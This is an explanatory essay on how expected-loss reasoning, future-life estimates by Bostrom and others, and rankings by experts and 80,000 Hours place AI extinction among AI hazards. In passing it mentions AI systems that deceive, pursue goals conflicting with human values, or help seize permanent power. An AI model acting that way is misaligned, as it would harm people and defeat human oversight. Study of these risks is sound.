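# Why extinction tops expected-value rankings of AI hazards, and what the order depends on

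## What does it mean for extinction to dominate a ranking of AI hazards?

Risk analysts commonly compare hazards by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Among the hazards of AI, fraud and privacy violations already hurt people every day, AI-assisted weapons might one day kill a great many, and some researchers think AI could kill every human being. Where extinction ranks among these hazards depends heavily on whose lives are counted. The loss is very large even if only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, but including everyone who would have lived later makes it so much larger that extinction can rank first even at a probability of one in a million.

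Extinction dominates a ranking of AI hazards when its expected loss is so much larger than the others that no realistic change to the other entries would displace it, and when this holds for almost any probability of extinction that a person might defend. This is a stronger condition than ranking first, because a hazard that ranks first by a narrow margin can lose its place if someone revises an estimate.

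### Ranking by expected loss

The Society for Risk Analysis glossary (2018) defines a hazard as a source of risk whose potential consequences relate to harm. A hazard has no probability of its own. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. So a "ranking of AI hazards" is, strictly, a ranking of the risks those hazards pose given existing safeguards, and better safeguards against one hazard will move it down the list.

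If a hazard has only one scenario, with probability $p$ and damage $d$, its expected loss is $p \times d$. Where it could play out in several ways, the analyst adds up the products, as in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook:

$$E(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, d_i$$

A hazard might have a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people and a separate 1% chance of killing 50,000. The first scenario contributes 100 expected deaths and the second 500, for a total of 600. The rarer scenario supplies five-sixths of the total, though neither its probability nor its death toll is extreme.

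Ordinary guidance on risk management comes close to this rule. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on a severity scale whose top step begins at about a million deaths. It cites ISO 31000, the risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as advising organisations to prioritise risks by "likelihood-weighted impact" and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. The standard itself, *Risk management* (ISO, 2018), is looser and does not require multiplying likelihood by impact. It lists likelihood and the magnitude of consequences among several factors that an analyst should consider, alongside volatility and confidence levels, and each organisation decides how to determine the level of risk. ISO confirmed this edition in 2023 and offers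 it as guidance, not as a basis for certification. Likelihood-weighted impact is therefore best understood as a common way of applying the standard.

The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick call the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products match. They prefer to describe a risk with a curve that plots each level of damage against the probability of damage at least that bad. But two such curves can cross, and then neither risk is clearly larger, so the curves don't always give a ranking. Much of the appeal of using a single number per hazard is that it always gives an order or a tie.

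The Society for Risk Analysis accepts expected loss as one of several measures of risk, but adds that it can be informative for large populations and individual risk "but not otherwise". An insurer with a million policies will see average losses close to the expected figure. An expected loss of 8,000 lives from extinction, however, doesn't match any possible outcome, since either everybody dies of it or nobody does. One can still use the number to guide a choice, but the justification has to come from a theory of rational choice under uncertainty, because extinction can happen at most once and its losses can't average out over many cases.

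### Extinction and existential catastrophe

"Extinction" and "existential catastrophe" are not synonyms. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, begins with the simplest definition of existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe has to be dying out too early. Second, evolved descendants or AI systems that were also intelligent and sentient might succeed humans, and the end of *Homo sapiens* would then not have to be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She also allows for a case in which AI systems with no sentience replace humanity and go on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives go well. Her revised definition refers to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

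The repaired version still leaves out much of what worries people who study these risks. Greaves gives three such cases:

- A nuclear war or a pandemic kills most people, the survivors live at subsistence level, and technological civilisation never returns.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people from then on live badly.
- Extreme climate change permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

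Humanity survives in all of these, yet the future could lose most of its value. Greaves therefore moves towards a broader definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She measures that value as the difference between humanity's current prospects and its immediate, painless extinction. She deliberately leaves "large fraction" vague, suggesting 90% but calling 50% reasonable too. A permanent collapse that destroyed 60% of the future's value would therefore be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one.

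In one of Greaves's test cases, a dictatorship has taken over the world and AI technology has made its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. Greaves would prefer a definition on which the existential catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when people later discover that the regime is permanent. On that definition, billions of people could live through an existential catastrophe without knowing it had occurred, which is impossible with extinction.

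Extinction in the narrow sense, the death of all humans with no successors, is then one kind of existential catastrophe, provided that the future it cuts off would have been very good on balance. Greaves openly assumes that it would have been, and notes that some views in population ethics, the study of how to value the existence of people, may not support this assumption. Existential catastrophe also includes outcomes other than extinction, so it is at least as likely as extinction and perhaps much more likely. An analyst who uses an estimate for existential catastrophe as the estimate for extinction may overstate the chance that everyone dies, and will overlook hazards such as permanent dictatorship, which should be ranked separately.

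### Four example hazards

Four hazards with invented numbers make the effect of each assumption easy to see. None of the figures is an estimate of anything.

Hazard A is certain to happen and does harm equal to the loss of 100,000 lives. The harm could be, for example, small injuries to a great many people, converted into lives at an agreed rate. Hazard B has a 5% chance of killing 1 million people, and hazard C has a 0.5% chance of killing 100 million. Hazard D has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. That probability is deliberately low, so that if D ranks high, it must be because of the size of the harm. Actual forecasts are far higher. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

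The calculation also assumes that a future life counts as much as a present one, and that hazards A to C do not change the number of people who will live after them. It uses $10^{16}$ for the number of future lives, which is low compared with other published estimates.

| Hazard | Probability | Size of the harm | Expected loss, present lives only | Expected loss with $10^{16}$ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
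| A | certain | equal to 100,000 lives | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| B | 5% | 1 million deaths | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| C | 0.5% | 100 million deaths | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| D | 1 in 1,000,000 | extinction | 8,000 | $10^{10}$ |

If only present lives count, the order is C, A, B, D. Extinction (D) comes last, with less than a sixth of the expected loss of B. If future lives count too, D comes first, with 20,000 times the expected loss of C, which is second. The order among A, B and C stays the same. Both columns use the same evidence about AI and the same one-in-a-million probability for D.

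The second column of losses also shows how extinction dominates the ranking. If a fifth hazard were certain to kill all but a few million of the people now alive, but the survivors rebuilt and the later population was as large as it would otherwise have been, the expected loss would be a little under 8 billion lives. Hazard D will almost surely never happen, but it still ranks higher because its expected loss is 10 billion. On these assumptions, no hazard that leaves the size of the later population unchanged can rank above D, however probable it is, because it can kill at most the roughly 8 billion people now alive.

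### The break-even probability

How likely would extinction have to be to draw level with a given rival? Write $L$ for the rival's expected loss, $N$ for the number of lives that extinction would cost, and $p$ for the probability of extinction. The expected loss from extinction is $p \times N$, which equals $L$ when

$$p^{*} = \frac{L}{N}$$

This is the break-even probability, above which extinction ranks higher than the rival hazard. Against hazard A, if only the 8 billion people now alive are at stake, it is 100,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 80,000. If $10^{16}$ lives are at stake, it falls to $10^{-11}$, or 1 in 100 billion.

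| Rival | Break-even probability, 8 billion lives | Break-even probability, $10^{16}$ lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| B | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 200 billion |
| C | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 20 billion |

Extinction ranks first only if it beats its strongest rival, which is hazard C, so the row for C is the relevant comparison. Hazard D's probability of one in a million is about 60 times too small to beat C if only present lives count, but 20,000 times larger than necessary if future lives count too.

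The formula is useful because people don't have to agree on a probability, only on which side of the break-even point it lies. With 8 billion lives at stake, the break-even point is 1 in 16,000. Two informed people could disagree over whether the chance of extinction from AI is above or below that, and evidence about the systems and their safeguards might bring them closer. If the break-even point is 1 in 20 billion, it is hard to imagine what evidence would persuade anyone that the chance is lower. People would then be arguing about the value of $N$, or about whether probabilities that small should guide decisions at all, rather than about AI.

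### Ranking hazards and ranking actions

Deciding what to do about hazards takes more than ranking them by size, because the largest hazard might have no known remedy while a smaller one might have an easy one. ISO treats the choice of remedy as a separate step, in which an organisation balances the benefits of each option against its costs, effort and disadvantages. The relevant measure for that choice is the expected loss that an action removes per unit of effort.

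Suppose one unit of effort, such as a year's work by a fixed number of people, would remove the following shares of the four hazards. These numbers are also invented, and the expected losses include the $10^{16}$ future lives.

| Hazard | Expected loss | Share that one unit of effort removes | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| B | 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 |
| C | 500,000 | 1% | 5,000 |
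| D | $10^{10}$ | one part in a million | 10,000 |

The hazards rank D, C, A, B by expected loss, but A, D, C, B by how much the next unit of effort achieves. Hazard A has a hundred-thousandth of D's expected loss, but that unit is better spent on A because people know how to reduce it.

This is a reason to be careful with Saeri and colleagues' advice, drawn from ISO 31000, to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. In the example, that rule would send more than 99.99% of all effort to D, even if it accomplished nothing there. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, points out that even working down a list of actions ordered by benefit per unit of effort can fail to pick the best set when the actions' uncertain benefits are correlated. For instance, two highly ranked safety measures might rest on the same untested assumption about how AI systems behave. If that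 assumption is wrong, both would fail, so a cautious planner may do better to replace one of them with a lower-ranked measure that doesn't depend on it.

The size of the future still matters when we rank actions instead of hazards. Hazard D comes second in the last table only because the effort spent on it achieves so little. If one unit removed three parts in a million of D's probability instead of one, it would save 30,000 expected lives and D would lead that order as well. Greaves also argues for working on existential risk in terms of actions, saying that the catastrophes are so large that reducing their probability "by even a tiny amount" could plausibly score very highly in expected value. With $10^{16}$ lives at stake, D would overtake A if one unit cut the probability of extinction by just over two in a trillion.

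## How does the size of the future turn a tiny probability into the largest expected loss?

The figure of $10^{16}$ future lives, which puts hazard D first, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that so many people could live in the future that even a tiny cut in the risk of existential catastrophe does more good than almost anything else a person could do. This is called the astronomical-stakes argument, and its central idea is older than Bostrom's numbers.

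### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference in badness between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

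With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the total war would also kill the remaining 80 million. If only those deaths count, the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times worse than the step from the 99% war to extinction. If extinction also means the loss of $10^{16}$ future lives, the second step is more than a million times worse than the first. This assumes that the 80 million survivors of the 99% war rebuild. If they never did, that war would also be an existential catastrophe, and much of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

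Parfit thought two kinds of people could agree with him. Utilitarians would point to the happiness that extinction prevents, and people who care most about science, art and moral progress would point to the future achievements it prevents. But valuing those achievements doesn't give a number, so it can't settle whether a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worse than a 0.5% chance of 100 million deaths. Bostrom gets a number by counting lives.

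### From speed to safety

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) first estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about $10^{13}$ stars. He estimates that, with advanced technology, the energy of one star could power $10^{42}$ computer operations per second, while a human brain performs about $10^{17}$. Each star could then run $10^{25}$ simulated minds, and the supercluster $10^{38}$. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means losing $10^{38}$ potential lives, or roughly $10^{29}$ per second. For readers who doubt that computers could host minds, Bostrom repeats the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star and still gets a loss of more than $10^{13}$ potential lives per second.

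Bostrom concludes from these figures that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, and he shortens their instruction to maximise expected utility to "Minimize existential risk!" His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the resources of the supercluster would last a billion years, raising the chance of ever using them by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years of use. Bostrom therefore says a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years in exchange for one percentage point less existential risk.

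Later writers often say "astronomical waste" when they mean the loss from extinction. An Effective Altruism Forum entry titled *astronomical waste* suggests keeping that phrase for the cost of delay and using "astronomical stakes" for the cost of failure. The difference matters because someone trying to avoid delay would hurry, while someone trying to avoid failure would wait if waiting made success a little more likely.

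### Bostrom's three estimates

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives three estimates of how much life the future could hold. The lowest assumes that humans never leave Earth, and that the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people. That makes $10^{18}$ years of human life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each.

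He estimates $10^{34}$ life-years for biological humans across the accessible universe. He assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet on which a billion people could live for a billion years. That averages $10^{15}$ life-years per star, so the total implies about $10^{19}$ stars within reach.

The largest estimate, $10^{54}$ life-years, is for emulated minds, computer programs that reproduce how a human brain works. Bostrom reuses his 2003 figures for computing power, which imply that a star could power $10^{25}$ minds at once, and assumes the average star lasts 5 billion years. The total is equivalent to $10^{52}$ lives of 100 years each.

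The last two estimates use about the same number of stars but differ by a factor of $10^{20}$, almost entirely because the biological one allows an average of a million people per star and the computational one allows $10^{25}$ minds per star. Whether software can be conscious therefore affects the total far more than any likely discovery about the number of stars.

Bostrom presents all three figures as lower bounds on what is possible, not as forecasts. To get an expected number of lives, one has to multiply each figure by the chance that humanity (or its successors) would reach it.

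### Two calculations

Bostrom then works out what a small cut in existential risk is worth. He first takes a cut of one millionth of one percentage point, which is $10^{-8}$, and applies it to the Earth-bound estimate:

$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

The cut is worth 100 million lives, or in Bostrom's words at least a hundred times the value of a million lives.

For the second calculation he uses the $10^{52}$ lives of emulated minds, but gives that figure only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves $10^{50}$ expected lives. He also makes the cut in risk much smaller, at one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-20}$. The result should be:

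$$10^{52} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30}$$

However, the paper values this cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or $10^{20}$, which is too low by a factor of 10 billion.

The mistake understates Bostrom's own case, so correcting it doesn't weaken his conclusion. Even $10^{20}$ lives is more than 10 billion times the number of people now alive. In most cost-benefit calculations, an error of a factor of ten can reverse the decision, but Bostrom's conclusion would survive almost any mistake in the arithmetic. It depends nearly entirely on whether one accepts the method.

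### Greaves and MacAskill's version

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares what the same money could achieve in the near future and in the far future, which begins roughly a century from now. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. The paper is also a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (eds. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

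The 2021 paper's benchmark for near-term good is insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for about \$4,000, or 0.025 lives per \$100. If spending on the far future can do much better than this, a society should choose how to spend money it is free to use on any cause based on the effects on the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill base their estimates of the number of future lives on six scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*. Newberry multiplies the number of centuries civilisation might last by the number of people who might live in each.

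| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, biological | $10^{4}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Earth, digital | $10^{4}$ | $10^{14}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Solar System, biological | $10^{8}$ | $10^{19}$ | $10^{27}$ |
| Solar System, digital | $10^{7}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| Milky Way, biological | $10^{11}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{36}$ |
| Milky Way, digital | $10^{11}$ | $10^{34}$ | $10^{45}$ |

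The lowest figure is a hundredth of Bostrom's $10^{16}$, because Newberry assumes an Earth-bound humanity would last about a million years, like a typical mammal species, rather than a billion.

An average over these scenarios depends almost entirely on the largest one that a person thinks possible. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of the biological Milky Way scenario contributes $10^{32}$ expected lives by itself. By comparison, a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least $10^{24}$, which would follow from even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that scenario. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that the expected number is very large, though Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, finds Richard Chappell's reply to Thorstad persuasive.

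Greaves and MacAskill accept that one could object to a case resting only on tiny chances of speculative futures, so they also use a low estimate of $10^{18}$ future lives and a restricted one of $10^{14}$. The restricted estimate excludes digital minds and space settlement. With that estimate, reducing extinction risk by $10^{-8}$, as in Bostrom's first calculation, is worth a million lives.

The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, so a large future alone doesn't give those actions a large expected value. Greaves and MacAskill reply that extinction is permanent and that survival, once secured, could last a very long time. An action that makes survival more likely can therefore matter even in the distant future. They add that if no good intervention exists yet, a society could pay for research to find one, or save its money until one appears.

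Their estimates of the expected lives gained per \$100 are as follows.

| Spending | With $10^{24}$ future lives | With $10^{18}$ | With $10^{14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

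The asteroid estimate has the best evidence. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that an asteroid at least 10 km wide hits the Earth in the next century at 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that early detection would reduce this danger by 5%. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most \$1.2 billion. With $10^{14}$ future lives, this spending does about 1/800 as much good per dollar as bednets. The original survey of the sky, which found most of the large asteroids for \$71 million, did better, at 0.05 lives per \$100.

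For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century and that \$1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of the cases. Spending \$1 billion would then reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and spending \$100 would reduce it by one in a trillion. The 0.1% is well below the median of about 5% in the surveys they cite. The 1% is their own judgement, and they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

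Of the options still open, only AI beats bednets in the last column, so on the most cautious view of the future the whole case depends on the estimate with the least evidence behind it. Even so, that estimate would have to be 4,000 times too high for AI to do no better than bednets. The estimate also covers catastrophes other than extinction, because Greaves and MacAskill include futures in which an AI system, or a dictator with its help, rules a very large population for as long as civilisation lasts. Their AI figure therefore supports giving priority to existential catastrophe, but only partly supports putting extinction first.

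The estimates also apply only to the next money spent. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney likewise conclude in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument supports only a rather minimal form of the view, although many longtermists hold a much more sweeping one.

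### What the argument assumes

Someone could accept every number above and still reject the ranking. To get from a count of possible lives to first place for extinction, one also has to accept four claims about value:

- **Value adds up across lives.** A billion good lives are worth a billion times as much as one, however many other people exist. Bostrom relaxes this slightly in 2003, saying that it is enough if some significant part of what matters adds up in this way.
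- **It makes no difference when a life occurs.** Bostrom says his conclusion can tolerate some discounting of the future, but a constant yearly rate has to be extremely low. If a billion people lived on Earth at all times and each year counted for 1% less than the one before, a billion years of human life would be worth only about a billion present lives. Hazard D would go back to last place.
- **Lives that have not begun count.** Extinction is then bad for more than the people it kills, because it also prevents good lives from ever starting.
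- **Outcomes count in proportion to their probability.** A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10^{16}$ lives is exactly as bad as the certain loss of $10^{10}$.

The future lives also have to be good ones on average, as Greaves and MacAskill and Bostrom all assume.

Greaves and MacAskill think their argument still holds under several changes to these claims, including some other views in population ethics, some kinds of risk aversion, and giving extra weight to people who are worse off. They are less confident about the treatment of very small probabilities, which they say may be essential to the argument. Weighing outcomes strictly in proportion to their probability can lead to fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any guaranteed modest gain.

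### What follows for hazards A to D

If all four claims hold, D stays first on every estimate of the number of future lives given so far. With $10^{14}$ future lives, D's expected loss is 100 million lives, 200 times that of C. With $10^{24}$, D's expected loss is $10^{18}$ lives, 2 trillion times that of C.

The argument also implies that even a very deadly hazard should be judged mainly by its effect on the chance of existential catastrophe. In the example, A to C were assumed to have no effect on how many people live later. Suppose instead that hazard C, if it happened, would raise the chance of later extinction by 1 in 100 million, perhaps because a weakened world would cope less well with the next disaster. With $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, that increase adds an expected loss as large as the 100 million immediate deaths, so it doubles C's expected loss. If the increase were one in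 a million, the immediate deaths would make up only about 1% of the total.

Bostrom turns this into a rule, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If only D can cause one, someone following maxipok would work on D alone and treat A, B and C as equally unimportant.

Maxipok can conflict with the expected-loss calculation that is supposed to justify it. In the earlier example, Maxipok favours D, even though a unit of effort spent on A saved twice as many expected lives. Expected loss favours D only if more than $2 \times 10^{16}$ lives are at stake. Maxipok is therefore a safe shortcut only when the future is so large, or the available cut in risk so big, that an action's other benefits hardly matter.

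Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb for setting priorities. He says it is not an absolute principle, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral aim. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi object that it also ignores how much better some futures without a catastrophe could be than others.

Maxipok and maximin lead to very different choices, as Bostrom explains. Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Nobody can remove every risk of extinction. Bostrom's example is a vacuum phase transition, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that could have started in a distant galaxy long ago and might reach the Earth at any moment. Since the worst outcome of every action therefore includes extinction, maximin favours whichever action goes best if extinction is about to happen. Among the four hazards, it would favour relieving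 the injuries that A is already causing, and it would give no reason to make D less likely unless someone could rule out extinction from every cause.

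## Do published rankings of AI hazards put extinction first?

Few published rankings of AI hazards put extinction first by name. The most detailed ranking, the survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, has no entry for extinction, and its severity scale gives the end of humanity the same score as a loss of \$100 billion. Other rankings put AI catastrophe first, but they usually include catastrophes that humanity would survive, and not all of them depend on counting future lives.

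### How the experts rated 24 risks

The survey is a Delphi study: the experts answered anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. It had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three. The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a classification that combines 74 earlier ones. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they had relevant knowledge, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

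For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. A risk's mean severity is its average level, with negligible counting as 1 and catastrophic as 5.

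Five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

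"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as deception and weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accidents. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only cases where people deliberately use AI as a weapon. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics, but no estimate fell below 5%.

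These probabilities of catastrophe are high, but little can be inferred from them about extinction. The 24 categories mostly sort risks by where the harm comes from, and risks in several of them could end in extinction. An expert who feared that AI would kill everyone could express this only by assigning points to the top level for dangerous capabilities, for weapons, or for AI systems that pursue their own goals.

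### Why extinction cannot dominate this ranking

The top level of the scale starts at 1 million deaths and includes an "existential threat to humanity". It also covers other kinds of harm, such as financial losses of \$100 billion or more and a global loss of privacy. A hazard that was certain to kill everyone and one that was certain to cost \$100 billion would both score 5.

Averaging also hides differences. The steps between levels are equal, so moving one percentage point from severe to catastrophic raises the mean by 0.01, as much as moving it from negligible to minor. In the first case the harm might grow from 100,000 deaths to the death of everyone, and in the second from small injuries to serious ones. In the table above, weapons and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, although the experts thought catastrophe was noticeably more likely from weapons.

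The example hazards show how far this can change an order. Suppose that each hazard either does its stated harm or does negligible harm.

| Hazard | Level if it happens | Mean severity | Expected loss, present lives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.00 | 100,000 |
| B | 4 | 1.15 | 50,000 |
| C | 5 | 1.02 | 500,000 |
| D | 5 | 1.000004 | 8,000 |

The order is now A, B, C, D, however many future lives we estimate. Raising the probability of D also has little effect on the order. If D had a 3% chance of causing extinction, it would score 1.12 and still rank below B, even though its expected loss would be 240 million present lives, 4,800 times that of B.

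Saeri and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They say harms on the same level may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule, which they put on the top level, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also warn that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture. After a pilot test, they raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from \$10 billion to \$100 billion, because some risks already cause more than \$10 billion of damage a year.

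The probabilities need similar caution because they are averages of the panel's beliefs, not measured frequencies. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts and have no record of accurate forecasting. They disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%, but one tournament set its threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths.

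### Rescoring one entry

How much could the missing information matter? Take dangerous capabilities, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. If every such catastrophe killed exactly 1 million people, the expected loss would be 215,000 lives. Now suppose that 1% of that probability is for extinction. The study did not ask for this share, so the 1% is only an illustration:

$$0.215 \times 0.01 \times 8 \times 10^{9} \approx 17 \text{ million}$$

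Extinction would then add about 17 million expected deaths, 80 times the original total, without counting future lives. Expected deaths from extinction would equal the original total even if only one in 8,000 of the possible catastrophes killed everyone.

The comparison with false information also depends on the assumed death toll. If all catastrophes killed 1 million people, dangerous capabilities would have 1.7 times the expected loss of false information. If 1% of the catastrophes from dangerous capabilities were extinctions and none of those from false information were, the ratio would be about 136. Both results fit the experts' answers, so we can't tell from the study whether they would put extinction first.

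One survey question did not use the severity scale and instead asked all 272 experts to pick the three of 24 risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The experts' choices were spread widely rather than concentrated on the risks most likely to end in extinction. But this question also asked about harm before 2030, so an expert who expected extinction in 2045 had no reason to take it into account.

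### Rankings without a low ceiling

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, ranks the world's problems and counts some catastrophes as larger than others. The top three problems on its current list are, in order, AI systems that gain power while their goals conflict with human values, people who use AI to seize and keep power, and catastrophic pandemics. AI has ranked first since 2016, initially as a single problem. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation's old profile mostly concerned misaligned AI, and that more issues had become apparent as the technology advanced.

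80,000 Hours puts existential catastrophe from AI at the top of its ranking. That category includes extinction, but also an AI-assisted seizure of power, which people could survive. The ranking is based on the value of extra work on each problem, which depends on the problem's scale, how many people already work on it, and how much progress more work would bring. AI could therefore lose its place if enough of the site's readers moved into AI safety, even if it remained just as dangerous.

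An older 80,000 Hours scoring method, set out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, defines a problem's scale by how much better the world would be if someone solved it. Cancer causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria causes 2.7%, so cancer has about three times the scale. The scores are logarithmic and run from 0 to 16. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, two points represent a factor of ten, so 16 points cover a 100-million-fold difference in scale.

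A logarithmic score also makes large differences look small, but a reader who knows the scoring rule can recover them. With $10^{16}$ future lives, hazard D would score 8.6 points more than C for scale, because its expected loss is 20,000 times larger. If only present lives counted, D would score 3.6 points less. After also allowing for neglectedness and solvability, 80,000 Hours in 2016 rated AI more than 1,000 times as promising as health in developing countries, a gap of over six points.

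80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* openly relies on future lives. It repeats Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars and offers a deliberately simple estimate of 1 million future generations, one per century for 100 million years. With today's population in each generation, that would be $8 \times 10^{15}$ lives, close to Bostrom's lowest estimate.

Yet 80,000 Hours doesn't think its order depends on those lives alone. It says AI and biological risks "would plausibly still be our top issues" if it cared only about humans now alive, but still believed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can) might arrive by 2030 and transform the world. Global health might come first only if 80,000 Hours also gave up its views on AI, its focus on catastrophic risks and its willingness to back uncertain projects.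 The list doesn't include a calculation to support this judgement.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that is not aligned with human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He means these figures to show only orders of magnitude.

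Ord's table needs no estimate of future lives, because it ranks hazards only by their probability of causing an existential catastrophe. Among the example hazards, D would come first because A, B and C can't cause one. Future lives matter to the reason for making such a table. *The Precipice* also covers the moral importance of future generations, as 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* notes. A reader who doesn't accept that argument can still use Ord's probabilities, but would need another table to compare AI takeover with a pandemic that kills 100 million people.

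In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the best-known public statement about extinction from AI, a single sentence whose signatories call for work on this risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". 80,000 Hours reports that hundreds of AI scientists signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies. The sentence contains no ranking, no probabilities and no reference to future generations. Someone could sign it because extinction would prevent $10^{16}$ future lives, or because it would kill 8 billion people and seems fairly likely.

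### Separate budgets for different moral views

A funder who accepts that extinction has by far the largest expected loss could end up spending all its money on preventing it, even while doubting the assumptions behind that estimate. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, avoids this by dividing its money between what it calls worldviews.

A worldview combines moral values with beliefs about how the world works and how best to change it. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) gives the example of chickens, which some people think have almost no moral significance and others think matter at least 1–10% as much as humans. Open Philanthropy decided to put significant resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible, rather than simply follow its best guess on such questions, which might have led it to fund only animal welfare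 or only work on catastrophic risks.

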